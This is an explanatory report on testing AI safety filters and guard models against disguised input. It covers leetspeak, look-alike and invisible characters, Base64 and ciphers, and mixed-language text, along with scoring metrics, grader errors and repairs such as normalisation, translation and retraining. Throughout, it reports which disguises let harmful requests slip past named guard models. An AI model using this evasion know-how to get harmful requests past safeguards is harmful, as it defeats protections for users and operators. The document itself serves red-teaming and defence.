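Testers can translate an English suite, adapt it to each language, or write new items in each language. Röttger and colleagues had native speakers with experience in hate speech research adapt the idioms, insults and target groups in the English cases so that the statements would sound natural.

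About 89% of the statements came from templates, which are sentences with a gap for a word or phrase. A template such as "I want [food] on my pizza" works for most English food words. Russian nouns change form with grammatical case, so "ананас" ("pineapple") becomes "с ананасом" in "with pineapple" and "без ананаса" in "without pineapple". If the tester's program inserts the dictionary form everywhere, many of the supposedly plain sentences will contain grammatical errors. The multilingual suite therefore has separate gaps for different cases, genders and numbers in languages that need them.

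Three native speakers then checked each of the 36,582 statements against written guidelines. They disagreed more often than the English suite's annotators had. The language experts reviewed the disagreements and attributed most of them to annotators not following the guidelines, so they kept all the statements. They also published the annotators' labels and marked the disputed statements, which lets other testers leave those out and see whether their results change.

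Adapting items to each language makes tests more natural but comparisons less exact. Röttger and colleagues warn that results across their languages are not strictly comparable. If the Spanish cases are harder than the German ones, a filter may score lower in Spanish even if it handles both languages equally well. A tester who wants natural items and fair comparisons could translate one core set closely into every language and add a second set written locally for each.

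A small suite can also vary the language of the policy. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a post from Mozilla.ai, describes a test with 30 scenarios in English and the same 30 in Farsi. General-purpose models answered them, and the filters judged each answer against both an English and a Farsi version of the policy. Testers can then distinguish problems with Farsi text from problems with a Farsi policy. A Farsi-speaking author rated the answers on the same five-point scale as the filters, but because there was only one rater, the study can't show how much people would disagree.

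Gupta and colleagues recommend comparing each mixed-language item with a single-language version of the same request, and separating the results by script, by how often the language changes and by where it changes. Counting foreign words is not enough, because the count doesn't show how often the language changes. "I want piña y queso on my pizza" contains three Spanish words but changes language twice, while "I want piña and queso on my pizza" contains two and changes language four times. Testers who use an LLM judge for these items should first compare its labels with those of bilingual people.

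### Crossing alteration, language and length

A filter may handle typing errors in English and plain text in Bangla but fail on typing errors in Bangla. To find such failures, the tester has to combine conditions. With eight alterations, five languages and four message lengths, there are

8 × 5 × 4 = 160

combinations, or cells. Each cell needs many items, since one message cannot give a reliable error rate. With 50 harmful seeds and 50 harmless twins, the full grid contains 16,000 altered messages. The tester also needs the plain versions in each language and at each length, which adds 5 × 4 × 100 = 2,000.

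*Pairwise coverage* reduces the number of cells by requiring only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of every other factor. Any pairwise plan still needs at least 8 × 5 = 40 cells to pair each of the eight alterations with each of the five languages.

Forty tests are enough in this case. The tester numbers the alterations from 0 to 7, the languages from 0 to 4 and the lengths from 0 to 3. For each pair of alteration and language, the tester adds their numbers, divides the sum by four and uses the remainder to pick the length. The next table shows the result for a filter with a limit of 512 tokens. The lengths are 20 tokens and three boundary values around the limit, and the pizza order is always at the end of the message.

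| Alteration | English | Spanish | Russian | Persian | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | 20 | 511 | 512 | 513 | 20 |
| Letter missing | 511 | 512 | 513 | 20 | 511 |
| Letter masked | 512 | 513 | 20 | 511 | 512 |
| Look-alike characters | 513 | 20 | 511 | 512 | 513 |
| Invisible characters | 20 | 511 | 512 | 513 | 20 |
| Spaces added | 511 | 512 | 513 | 20 | 511 |
| Sound-alike spelling | 512 | 513 | 20 | 511 | 512 |
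| Words translated | 513 | 20 | 511 | 512 | 513 |

Every row and every column contains all four lengths, so the plan covers every pair. The tester has to count tokens after altering the order, because "pineapple" with invisible characters may have many more tokens than "pineapple" alone.

Adding a factor doesn't always require more cells. If the order could appear at either the start or the end of the message, the full grid would double to 320 cells, but 40 cells could still cover every pair if the positions were chosen suitably.

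The main weakness of pairwise coverage is that it can miss failures that depend on three conditions at once. Suppose the filter fails only on Bangla messages that contain invisible characters and exceed 512 tokens. The table includes short Bangla messages with invisible characters and 513-token Bangla messages with other alterations, but no 513-token Bangla message with invisible characters. The filter would judge all of the included messages correctly, so the tester would not find the failure. The plan leaves out 120 of the 160 combinations, so a failure confined to one randomly chosen combination has a 75% chance of being missed.

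When a cell in the plan fails, the cause may be unclear. A miss on sound-alike spelling in Spanish at 513 tokens could come from the spelling, the language, the length or some combination. The tester then has to change one condition at a time, starting by sending the same order in a short message.

The plan also applies only one alteration to each message, although real messages sometimes combine several. Eight alterations form 28 pairs, and testing each pair in every language and at every length would add 560 cells. A tester could instead choose the few pairs most common in real messages.

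Some combinations may be impossible. Swapping letters makes little sense in Chinese, for example. Röttger and colleagues replaced the alphabetic spelling groups with three others for Mandarin. If two of the eight alterations didn't work in one language, the full grid would shrink to 152 cells and the pairwise minimum to 38.

Pairwise coverage tests fewer cells, but it doesn't reduce the amount of human checking. Harmless padding doesn't change how readable an order is, so people need to check each altered order only once, whatever the message length. Either plan therefore requires them to check 8 × 5 × 100 = 4,000 texts. Pairwise coverage does reduce the number of requests to the filter. At one request per second, the full grid and its plain versions take five hours, while the reduced plan takes an hour and 40 minutes. If the filter is cheap to run, its owner may as well use the full grid.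 For an expensive LLM judge, the owner could use the reduced plan after small changes and the full grid before a major release.

### Holding alterations back and running the suite again

Once developers have trained a filter on a suite, its score on that suite no longer shows how well it handles unfamiliar text. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained detectors on some of HateCheck's cases and tested them on others. The improvements carried over mostly to groups of test cases in the same class, and performance on ordinary hate speech data fell. They concluded that the detectors had overfitted to HateCheck's style of text.

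The tester should therefore hold back whole alterations, preferably from different classes, rather than just some of the messages. A filter trained on 1,000 messages with swapped letters will probably do well on another 100 of them. In the example above, developers might receive six of the eight alterations, while an independent tester keeps sound-alike spelling and invisible characters. Swapped letters would be a poor choice to hold back if the developers already had missing and masked letters, since all three damage a word in similar ways.

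Held-back items lose their value once developers use the results to repair the filter. The tester can then move them into the open part of the suite and prepare new ones. Wang and colleagues retrained a filter on examples of their own alterations, and its error rates fell sharply, but that result cannot show how the filter would handle an alteration it was not trained on.

The operator should rerun the suite after changing any part of the system, not just the filter. A new threshold changes which scores count as harmful, and a new tokeniser can change how much text fits within the length limit. If the protected model changes, the tester should also recheck which altered messages the new model can read. For each run, the tester should record the date and the versions of the filter, policy and protected model. An outside service may change without notice, so running a small, fixed set of items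 every week can show when its behaviour shifts.

Comparing verdicts item by item reveals more than comparing averages. Suppose an update makes the filter catch 30 orders it used to miss and miss 28 it used to catch. The total number of misses falls by only two, so the owner could easily overlook the 28 new failures. If all 28 are in Bangla, the update has made the filter worse for one group of customers.

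### Handling harmful test material

A test suite for a real filter contains harmful requests, altered in ways that get some of them past the filter. Anyone with both the suite and its results would know which messages get through. Bassani and Sanchez therefore withheld the test material from their study of 15 models. They left open sharing it once researchers had substantially addressed the weaknesses, and in a checklist published with the paper, they give the same reason for not yet discussing a licence.

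Röttger and colleagues published their multilingual suite, and Wang and colleagues released their code and data. Other teams can repeat these tests, find mistakes in the items and compare new filters on the same material. But developers may also train later filters on the published items, by accident or on purpose.

Whether to publish a test suite depends partly on what it contains. Publishing a short hateful statement gives readers little that they couldn't write themselves, but publishing a request for dangerous technical help, along with a disguise that gets it past a popular filter, could do more damage. One compromise could be to publish the policy, the method, the harmless twins and the error rates for each alteration, and give the harmful items only to researchers who agree to conditions of use. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the withheld file would also let anyone who later receives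 it check that it hasn't changed.

Only a few people in an organisation should have access to the harmful items, and a log should record who uses them. Demonstrations and bug reports can usually use harmless text, since "pinapple" shows a missing letter as well as a dangerous word would. A tester who only needs the filter's verdict should disconnect the protected model, because it could produce harmful answers that someone would have to store or delete.

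Sending items to a commercial service also gives its owner a copy. Before testing one, the tester should find out whether the contract allows such tests, how long the company keeps the text and whether it uses the text for training. If the company trains on the text, held-back items may soon become familiar to the filter. Test messages should also be labeled in the operator's own logs, or staff may mistake them for an attack by a real customer.

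The people who read the material also need protection. Wang and colleagues warned their annotators about the content at every stage, told them they could leave at any time and provided psychological counselling afterwards.

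## How test results are scored and misread

The same test can produce several error rates, depending on which items the tester counts. Suppose the pizzeria's owner sends a filter 100 pineapple orders, first in plain form and then with a letter missing. The filter should flag every one. The owner sorts the orders by each order's two verdicts.

| | Flagged with a letter missing | Missed with a letter missing |
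|---|---|---|
| Flagged in plain form | *a* = 64 | *b* = 16 |
| Missed in plain form | *c* = 8 | *d* = 12 |

### Choosing the denominator

With *n* orders in total, the miss rate is (*c* + *d*)/*n* on the plain orders and (*b* + *d*)/*n* on the altered ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change in miss rate:

Change in miss rate = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

Li and colleagues report an attack success rate instead. It leaves out every item that the filter missed in plain form, because an alteration cannot cause a miss that had already happened:

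Attack success rate = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang and colleagues use the same denominator but count the decisions that survived:

Share of originally correct decisions kept = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The owner's 100 orders therefore yield all of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on altered orders | 28 of 100 | 28% |
| New misses among all orders | 16 of 100 | 16% |
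| Change in miss rate | (16 − 8) of 100 | 8 points |
| Attack success rate | 16 of 80 | 20% |
| Originally correct decisions kept | 64 of 80 | 80% |

An owner who wants to know how many misspelled orders will get through needs the 28% figure. The other figures measure the effect of the missing letter. The change in miss rate is the smallest of these because eight new catches offset half of the new misses.

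The last two rows add up to 100% in this example, but not in *SinoGlyphBench*, because its version of the last measure includes harmless messages and requires the model to choose the right one of four labels. The models kept 75.7% of their correct decisions. The 24.3% they lost include false alarms and cases where a model confused one kind of harm with another, so that figure is not the share of previously caught harmful messages that the models let through.

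The attack success rate can make a poor filter look robust. Suppose a second filter flags only 50 of the plain orders and misses five of those when a letter is missing. Its attack success rate is 10%, half that of the first filter. But if it still misses the 50 orders it missed in plain form, it misses 55 of the altered orders, nearly twice as many as the first filter. The 50 orders it flagged were probably also the most obvious ones, which are harder to hide.

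The judges that Li and colleagues compared flagged between 79 and 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests, so each judge's rate covers a slightly different set of requests. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that every judge flagged. A smaller denominator also makes the results less precise. In a separate test on phishing emails, Jev flagged only 62 of 100 in plain form, and its highest attack success rate was 29%, with an uncertainty range of 18% to 40%.

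A high attack success rate may not mean that the filter made errors. One of Li and colleagues' changes altered what the message asked for, so that a harmless answer became possible. After this change, GPT-6 Astra let through 56% of the requests it had previously flagged, and Jev let through 9%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that letting such a message through is not necessarily a mistake. They did not record what a chatbot would have answered.

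Testers also have to decide how to count a filter's reply that contains no usable verdict. Wang and colleagues count it as a miss if the message was harmful, but not as a false alarm if the message was harmless. This rule suits a system that fails open, meaning it lets the message through when there is no verdict. A system that fails closed blocks the message, so the reply should count as a false alarm if the message was harmless, but not as a miss if it was harmful.

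### Detection minus false alarms

A test with harmless twins gives both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. One simple way to combine them is to subtract the share of harmless messages that a filter flags from the share of harmful ones:

*D* = (1 − miss rate) − false-alarm rate

A perfect filter has a *D* of 1. A filter that flags harmful and harmless messages equally often has a *D* of 0, whether it flags all of them or none. The table applies the formula to the leetspeak results from the Joint Research Centre's study of 15 models.

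| Model | *D*, plain text | Miss rate, leetspeak | False-alarm rate, leetspeak | *D*, leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0.99 | 0% | 92% | 0.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.99 | 10% | 21% | 0.69 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.72 | 41% | 3% | 0.56 |

Granite Guardian 3 8B has the lowest miss rate of the three, but its *D* is only 1.00 − 0.92 = 0.08, while Llama Guard's is 0.90 − 0.21 = 0.69. The two models did equally well on plain text, so Granite Guardian lost nearly all of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while Llama Guard lost less than a third.

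The reversal extends beyond these three models. The four Granite Guardian models had the four lowest miss rates on leetspeak but also the four lowest values of *D*. ShieldGemma 9B had the highest miss rate of all 15 models but ranks sixth by *D*. If Bassani and Sanchez had altered only the harmful prompts, the models that were worst at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones would have looked best on leetspeak. Other disguises gave different results. With spaces between the letters, Granite Guardian 3 8B has a *D* of 0.99, slightly above Llama Guard's 0.97.

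*D* gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit an operator whose customers mostly send harmless messages. Suppose 10,000 leetspeak messages arrive and 100 of them are harmful. At the rates in the table, Granite Guardian would catch all 100 and Llama Guard would catch 90, but Granite Guardian would also block about 7,000 more harmless messages than Llama Guard.

The comparison also depends on the threshold. If Granite Guardian gives harmful leetspeak higher scores than harmless leetspeak, raising its threshold could restore part of the difference between the two rates. The published rates don't show whether it would, because they cover only one threshold. The harmless prompts also weren't matched exactly to the harmful ones, so some of the difference may come from length or subject.

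### The best of several attempts

A person whose message is blocked can try again with another disguise. Bassani and Sanchez therefore also counted a harmful prompt as missed if at least one disguise of a given kind got it past the filter. This is best-of-several scoring, where "best" means the best result for the person trying to get past the filter.

Llama Guard 3 8B missed 22% of prompts with the vowels removed, 4% with full stops between letters, 3% with spaces between letters, 2% with words split in two, 13% with syllables reversed and 10% in leetspeak. The average is 9%. If each disguise had slipped past the filter on a random selection of prompts, unrelated to the others, the share with at least one miss would have been

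1 − (0.78 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.87 × 0.90) = 0.44

The actual figure in the study's table is 32%. (The text gives 30%, which is a neighbouring model's figure in the table.) It could have been as low as 22%, if every other disguise had worked only on prompts that also got through with their vowels removed, or as high as 54%, if no two disguises had worked on the same prompt.

The actual figure was below 44% because the misses overlapped. The six disguises produced 54 misses on only 32 prompts, an average of 1.7 per prompt. Most requests were apparently hard to hide with any of the disguises, though some were easy to hide with several. A developer could look for what the 32 prompts have in common before building a separate fix for each disguise.

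Misses overlapped even more for typing errors. The five types had miss rates between 6% and 13%. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 39%, but the study found 20%. Typing errors resemble one another more than the disguises do, and one of the five types was a mixture of the other four. A tester therefore learns less from five similar alterations than from five distinct ones.

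Best-of-several figures can only rise as a tester adds disguises, so a result for six disguises is not comparable with a result for three. They also describe a user who keeps trying. The average is a better estimate for someone who mistypes a question once, because that person has only one chance of getting past the filter. Bassani and Sanchez did not calculate the matching figure for harmless prompts, the share that the filter flags under at least one disguise. For Llama Guard, that share must be at least 21%, because it flagged 21% of harmless prompts written in leetspeak.

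### How much of a result is chance

A filter that misses none of 100 harmful items can still have a true miss rate of about 3%, because the probability of no misses at that rate is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 items with no misses. The items would also have to be a random sample of the harmful inputs the filter will receive, and test items rarely are.

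For matched pairs, the important numbers are *b* and *c*, the items whose verdicts changed. McNemar's test, a standard method for such data, combines them as

(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

If an alteration has no effect on the overall miss rate, the result exceeds 3.84 only about one time in 20. With 16 new misses and eight new catches, the pizzeria's result is 64/24, or 2.7. This is below 3.84, so the owner cannot conclude that missing letters raise the miss rate, although an attack success rate of 20% sounds convincing. With eight new misses and no new catches, the miss rate would also rise by eight points, but the result would be 8, which is strong evidence that missing letters raise it. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart if only the change in miss rate is published.

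A judge can give different verdicts on the same text. For each of two tasks, Li and colleagues sent each judge 200 unaltered messages two more times. They report in their text that the LLM judges changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their decisions, but their table lists 4.8% to 8.6% for harmful and harmless requests and 1.5% to 5.2% for emails. Jev changed 1.0% of its decisions on requests and none on emails.

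This instability inflates the attack success rate in particular, because that rate includes only orders the judge flagged on the first run. Suppose the judge flags a borderline order at first but would pass it half the time on later runs. If it passes the altered version, the tester counts a success, even though the alteration may have done nothing. Borderline orders that the judge passed on the first run are excluded, so chance changes in the other direction cannot offset the inflation. The change in miss rate includes both kinds of order, so their chance changes tend to cancel out.

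Testers can correct for this by sending the plain messages again and calculating an "attack success rate" for the unaltered text. If 5% of the flagged messages pass on the second attempt, a 6% success rate for an alteration is weak evidence that it has any effect. Li and colleagues instead compared their results with how often the judges changed their decisions. This is a rougher check because it includes changes between review and blocking, and neither outcome counts as a pass.

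Best-of-several scoring makes the problem worse. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of passing a flagged message each time, it would pass at least one of six identical copies for about a quarter of the messages. The share would be smaller in practice because real judges probably change their verdicts mostly on borderline messages. A tester should still give the plain version as many attempts as the altered ones.

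How stable a filter appears also depends on whether the tester records its scores or its final decisions. Jev's severity score changed on 75% of repeated requests, but few of the changes crossed a threshold, so the final decision was nearly always the same.

A large number of evaluations can make a result look more precise than it is. *SinoGlyphBench* has 176,916 pairs but only 980 source messages, each of which appears many times with different models and alterations, so a doubtful label on one message makes all of its pairs doubtful. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated their margins by resampling whole messages, which gave a range of 74.0% to 77.4% for the share of correct decisions kept. Treating every pair as independent would have given a margin of about 0.3 points on either side instead of 1.7. The 12 models tested are also a small sample of those an operator might use.

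### Public prompts and new prompts

In Young's study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public collections but 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. One possible reason is that the model had seen the public prompts during training.

The two sets also contained different proportions of harmful prompts. Young's totals imply that the public set had 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, whereas 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful. A model that lets nearly every prompt through would therefore score much better on the public set, even if it had never seen those prompts before. The published rates are detailed enough to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught in each set.

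| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% |

After this correction, Qwen3Guard's drop remains but Llama Guard's apparent 26-point loss disappears, since Llama Guard caught about one in five harmful prompts in each set. These estimates rely on the study's stated totals, but the counts for the separate sources add up to 100 more prompts than the total.

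A filter that loses little accuracy on new prompts may still be inaccurate. Young describes Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best at generalising because its accuracy fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% on public prompts to 49.7% on new ones. Qwen3Guard was far more accurate than Granite on public prompts but less accurate on new ones, so an operator needs both scores as well as the difference.

The new prompts were mostly ordinary sentences that presented a request as legitimate work. Of the 145, 47 used a research setting and 28 a business one. The drop is therefore evidence about reframed requests, but it is little evidence about misspellings, ciphers or other encodings. Some of the labels are also disputable. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into revealing information), which many policies would allow. Young's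 annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a filter that disagrees with them may be applying a different policy rather than making a mistake.

Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles expected to succeed, and puts the margin of error for results on those prompts at 8.2 percentage points. The results also cannot show whether Qwen3Guard memorised public prompts, learned their typical style or simply found the new ones harder. A tester could separate these explanations by writing new prompts in the same style as the public ones. A drop in score on those would point more clearly to memorisation.

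### When the grader is wrong

Testing a protected model requires a grader, often another program, to decide which of the model's answers are harmful. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave seven open models 250 prompts each, 50 of them encoded or otherwise disguised. Their first grader counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or had fewer than 50 characters, and counted every other answer as a successful attack.

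By this measure, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 40.8% against the newer Llama-3.1-8B. When Niloy and Rahaman replaced the grader with a language model that judged the content of each answer, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, a difference well within what chance would produce. A reader who saw only the first two rates could easily have concluded that Meta's changes had made the model less safe.

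Much of the original gap arose because the grader's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals such as "I can’t help with that" when the apostrophe was curly. At least 49 of the 102 supposed successes against Llama-3.1-8B were refusals of this kind, and removing only these lowers the success rate from 40.8% to 21.2%. A word list can miss "jalapeño" in the same way when the tilde is stored as a separate character. NFKC normalisation fixes that mismatch but does not merge straight and curly apostrophes.

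Because of the 50-character rule, the grader also wrongly counted a success when a model tried to decipher a message and produced a long, confused reply that neither refused nor gave a harmful answer. In the Cohere Labs test of mixed-language prompts, a score with only two categories would have counted such replies as safe. The same kind of reply can therefore make a model look better or worse, depending on the grader's default category.

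Changing the grader also raised other models' rates. Mistral-7B's rose from 39.6% to 62.0%, making it the most vulnerable of the seven, while Llama-3.1-8B went from most vulnerable to second least vulnerable. But nobody has properly checked the new grader against human labels. It read only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it ran on Phi-4, which was also one of the models it graded.

The new rates also depend heavily on what counts as harmful. The grader had separate labels for fully and partly harmful answers, and Niloy and Rahaman decided to combine them only after they had the results. For encoded and disguised requests, 62.3% of answers across all seven models were fully or partly harmful, but only 7.1% were fully harmful. The evidence that the gap between the two Llama models collapsed is much stronger than the evidence for either of these figures.

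A grader can also refuse to grade an answer, which happened 240 times in a test described in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). In the group of attacks with the most grader refusals, 152 of the 197 ungraded answers turned out to be harmful, probably because the grader was most likely to refuse the worst answers. Counting the ungraded answers as harmless would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. The study also reports the range of results between counting every ungraded answer as harmless and counting every one as harmful, which shows how much the missing grades matter.

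## What repairs achieve when they are tested

An operator can repair a filter by using software to clean up a message's characters, decode ciphers or translate the text before the filter checks it. The operator can also retrain, instruct or replace the filter, or monitor what the protected model does with the message before the customer reads the answer. Developers have usually tested these repairs on disguises they chose themselves. To interpret a reported success, a reader needs to know whether the training data contained the same disguises and whether false alarms rose.

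### Normalising characters

Whether normalisation has any effect can depend on the conversion used. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* tested a detector of AI-written text that missed 41% of texts when one letter in five was a look-alike. Applying NFKC first made no difference because it leaves such letters unchanged, but converting them with a table of look-alikes cut the figure to 2%. Normalisation can at best restore a classifier's performance on plain text, however, and at its standard threshold this detector also labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written.

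*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which also concerns AI-written text, describes a longer sequence in which software replaces look-alike characters, straightens curly quotation marks, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and removes extra spaces. These steps take almost no time, but they can damage text in languages other than English. Stripping accents turns the Russian "чай" (tea) into "чаи" (teas), and deleting every formatting character removes the non-joiner that some Persian words need. A filter for several languages therefore needs different rules for each.

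An early version of this detector also cleaned its training text, which removed disguised examples the classifier could have learned from. The final version therefore trains on raw text and cleans only the text it classifies.

*Baszta* (2026) tested a similar clean-up on a safety classifier for Polish. The clean-up converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, closes gaps between letters, shortens repeated letters and reverses leetspeak. It leaves numbers and web addresses alone, since reversing leetspeak everywhere could turn "table 4" into "table a". On 520 prompts, leetspeak lowered the average F1 across categories of harm from 0.496 to 0.415. The clean-up raised it to 0.471, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. But the developers had also trained the classifier on leetspeak, and they wrote the clean-up to reverse changes they had made themselves. It might help less with spellings invented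 by other people.

Cleaning text can also discard useful information. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (Abusaqer, 2026) keeps emoticons and punctuation because they may help distinguish between kinds of hate speech.

### Decoding known ciphers

Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard blocked none of 100 harmful requests encoded in Base64, and none in two related encodings. The filter in *Reflex-Guard* searches each message for text that looks like Base64, decodes it and labels the result as decoded before classifying it. This adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per request.

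Recognising that text is encoded is harder than decoding it. The word "cake" is valid Base64 but decodes to nonsense. ROT13 turns "green" into "terra", so a decoder that applied ROT13 wherever the result was also a word would change "green peppers" to "terra peppers". An operator can avoid this by having the filter check both the original and the decoded text, but that gives the filter two chances to raise a false alarm.

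*DecipherGuard* (2025) measured the delay from adding a decoding layer in front of a fine-tuned Llama Guard. Decoding Base64 took 0.2 milliseconds, and decoding a letter-shift cipher took 37 because the software may have to try all 25 possible shifts. The guard model itself took about 333 milliseconds, so even the slower decoder added only about 11%. The layer improved the paper's measure of blocked attacks by 18.58% and its measure of overall performance by 11.38%. These gains would not extend to ciphers that the layer has no decoder for.

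A general-purpose language model could decode a wider range of text, but its rewriting may change the filter's verdict in unexpected ways. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) illustrates this with requests hidden in pictures. It compared two systems that copied the text out of each picture and passed it to WildGuard. In one of them, a language model restated the text in ordinary prose before it reached WildGuard.

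| System | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the text, then check it | 2.4% | 24% |
| Copy, restate, then check | 12.0% | 43% |

Restating the text apparently removed features that had led WildGuard to flag both harmful and harmless requests. The operator would get 19 more direct answers per 100 harmless requests, but also about ten more successful attacks per 100 attempts. The harmless requests were designed to look suspicious, so either system would probably refuse ordinary users less often.

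### Translating before checking

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a filter that translates other languages into English. One program identifies the language, a second translates the message, and a guard model with 3 billion parameters writes a short assessment and then a verdict. The researchers trained the translator on harmful text because they suspected that existing translators had been trained on too little of it.

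The filter, which translates messages before a guard model checks them, was 97.2% accurate on 500 English texts but only 70.4% accurate on versions of those texts in 132 languages. Its miss rate rose from about 4% to 35%, and its false-alarm rate from about 1% to 23%. The guard model was the same throughout, so translation must account for most of the loss. The test may exaggerate the problem, though, because the texts went through machine translation twice, once to create the test and once inside the filter, while a message originally written in Nepali would go through it only once.

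The next table compares X-Guard's accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3 8B, which has about twice as many parameters and reads each language directly.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

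Translation helped in Hindi and Thai but not in French, Italian or Spanish, although the translator supported all three before the researchers trained it further. They traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They trained and tested X-Guard on labels from the same panel of language models, which may give X-Guard an advantage over Llama Guard.

X-Guard did better on mixed-language input, with 83% accuracy on 100 prompts, half of them harmless, compared with 62% for Llama Guard. But all 100 prompts combined separate questions in different languages. X-Guard's first program is designed to recognise that layout so that its second can translate the questions one at a time. The result may not hold for prompts that change language within a sentence, such as "Quiero piña on my pizza". Llama Guard also doesn't officially support any of the five languages in the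 test.

Upadhayay and Behzadan describe their system as a proof of concept and warn that it handles slang and culturally specific harm poorly. Translation also adds a point of failure to the filter.

### Training on altered examples

Retraining produced the largest improvement in any of these tests. In the *MTTM* study, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to detect abuse in English tweets. They then retrained it on the original data plus 300 altered abusive messages that it had missed, an addition of only about 2%.

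| Alteration | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Characters swapped | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Sound-alike spelling | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Words translated | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Harmless text added | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Two alterations combined | 81.4% | 3.5% |

Before the repair, the error-finding rate ranged from 12.0% to 81.4% across the alterations. After it, the range was 0% to 5.9%. Accuracy on unaltered tweets barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

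These results apply only to the kinds of alteration the model had trained on. All 300 added messages were also abusive, and the test contained no altered harmless ones, so the model may have learned to flag any misspelled tweet. This is a realistic concern because HiveTraceGuard-Pro tended to raise more false alarms on disguised text as it caught more disguised harmful requests.

A classifier can still make many errors when it is trained and tested on the same kinds of disguise. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports error rates for a classifier trained on disguised Korean text and tested on text from the same collection. The classifier misclassified 27% of texts altered by sound, 29% of those altered by appearance or transliteration, 35% of those with changed spacing or syllables, and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emoji. Some of these errors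 may be unrelated to the disguise.

The Korean results suggest that an operator could remove inserted symbols with software and use training examples mainly for sound-alikes. Inserted symbols caused the most errors after training, but they are among the easiest changes for software to undo, and Baidu's commercial filter missed none of the messages containing them. Sound-alikes caused the fewest errors after training, and normalisation cannot undo them. The software should keep emoji that carry meaning, since a message may consist of little else.

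### Warnings and more capable filters

Adding a warning to an LLM judge's instruction takes very little effort. For *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang and colleagues told the models that a message might contain deliberately altered characters. On text, the models then kept 84.6% of their originally correct decisions for split characters, up from 83.6% without the warning, and 77.6% for symbols from other scripts, up from 76.2%. In both cases, the warning restored only about 6% of the correct decisions lost to the disguise.

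Even this may overstate the warning's benefit. With the warning, accuracy on the unaltered messages fell from 65.1% to 64.4%, which left slightly fewer correct decisions for the alterations to reverse. Accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points on split characters and 1.4 points on symbols from other scripts.

An instruction to clean up the text helped much more in Zhuo and colleagues' maths tests. But after a content filter recovers a message, it must still apply the policy correctly, and errors of judgement were the largest group in *SinoGlyphBench*.

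A more capable filter can help more than a warning, but the large models in *SinoGlyphBench* varied widely in how well they handled the disguises. Operators therefore need to test the model they plan to use rather than rely on its size or reputation. They also have to pay to run it on every message, unless a cheaper filter selects which messages it checks.

### Reading the protected model's activations

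An activation probe does little better than guessing on ciphers that the protected model cannot read. The April 2026 study *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* found this with five unfamiliar ciphers. It also tested how well probing works once the model learns those ciphers, using conversations about biological harm.

The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The paper's own probe scored 99.90% on plain text but only 61% to 64% on the ciphers.

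The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the protected model, to read each cipher, using material that included ordinary conversations in cipher and lessons on encoding and decoding. They did not retrain the probe, but its AUROC rose to between 97.1% and 98.9%. The paper's table has 20 results across four types of probe, all at least 96%. Only two of them exceed 98.85%, although the paper's summary gives the recovered figure as over 98.85%.

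This is good evidence that a probe can still detect harm when a model learns a new cipher, because the probe's training included none of these ciphers. It does not show that probes can detect harm in text the model cannot read.

AUROC does not show how many messages the probe would block, though. If a cipher lowered every score by the same amount, harmful messages would outscore harmless ones as often as before, so AUROC would not change, but all the harmful messages could fall below the blocking threshold. The study reports neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate for ciphers at a fixed threshold, so an operator would need to measure both before relying on the probe.

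The paper's probe also transferred well between languages. Trained only on English, it reached an AUROC of 99.66% on text in other languages, compared with 99.74% after multilingual training. An operator with access to the protected model's activations may therefore not need a translator, at least for languages the model handles well.

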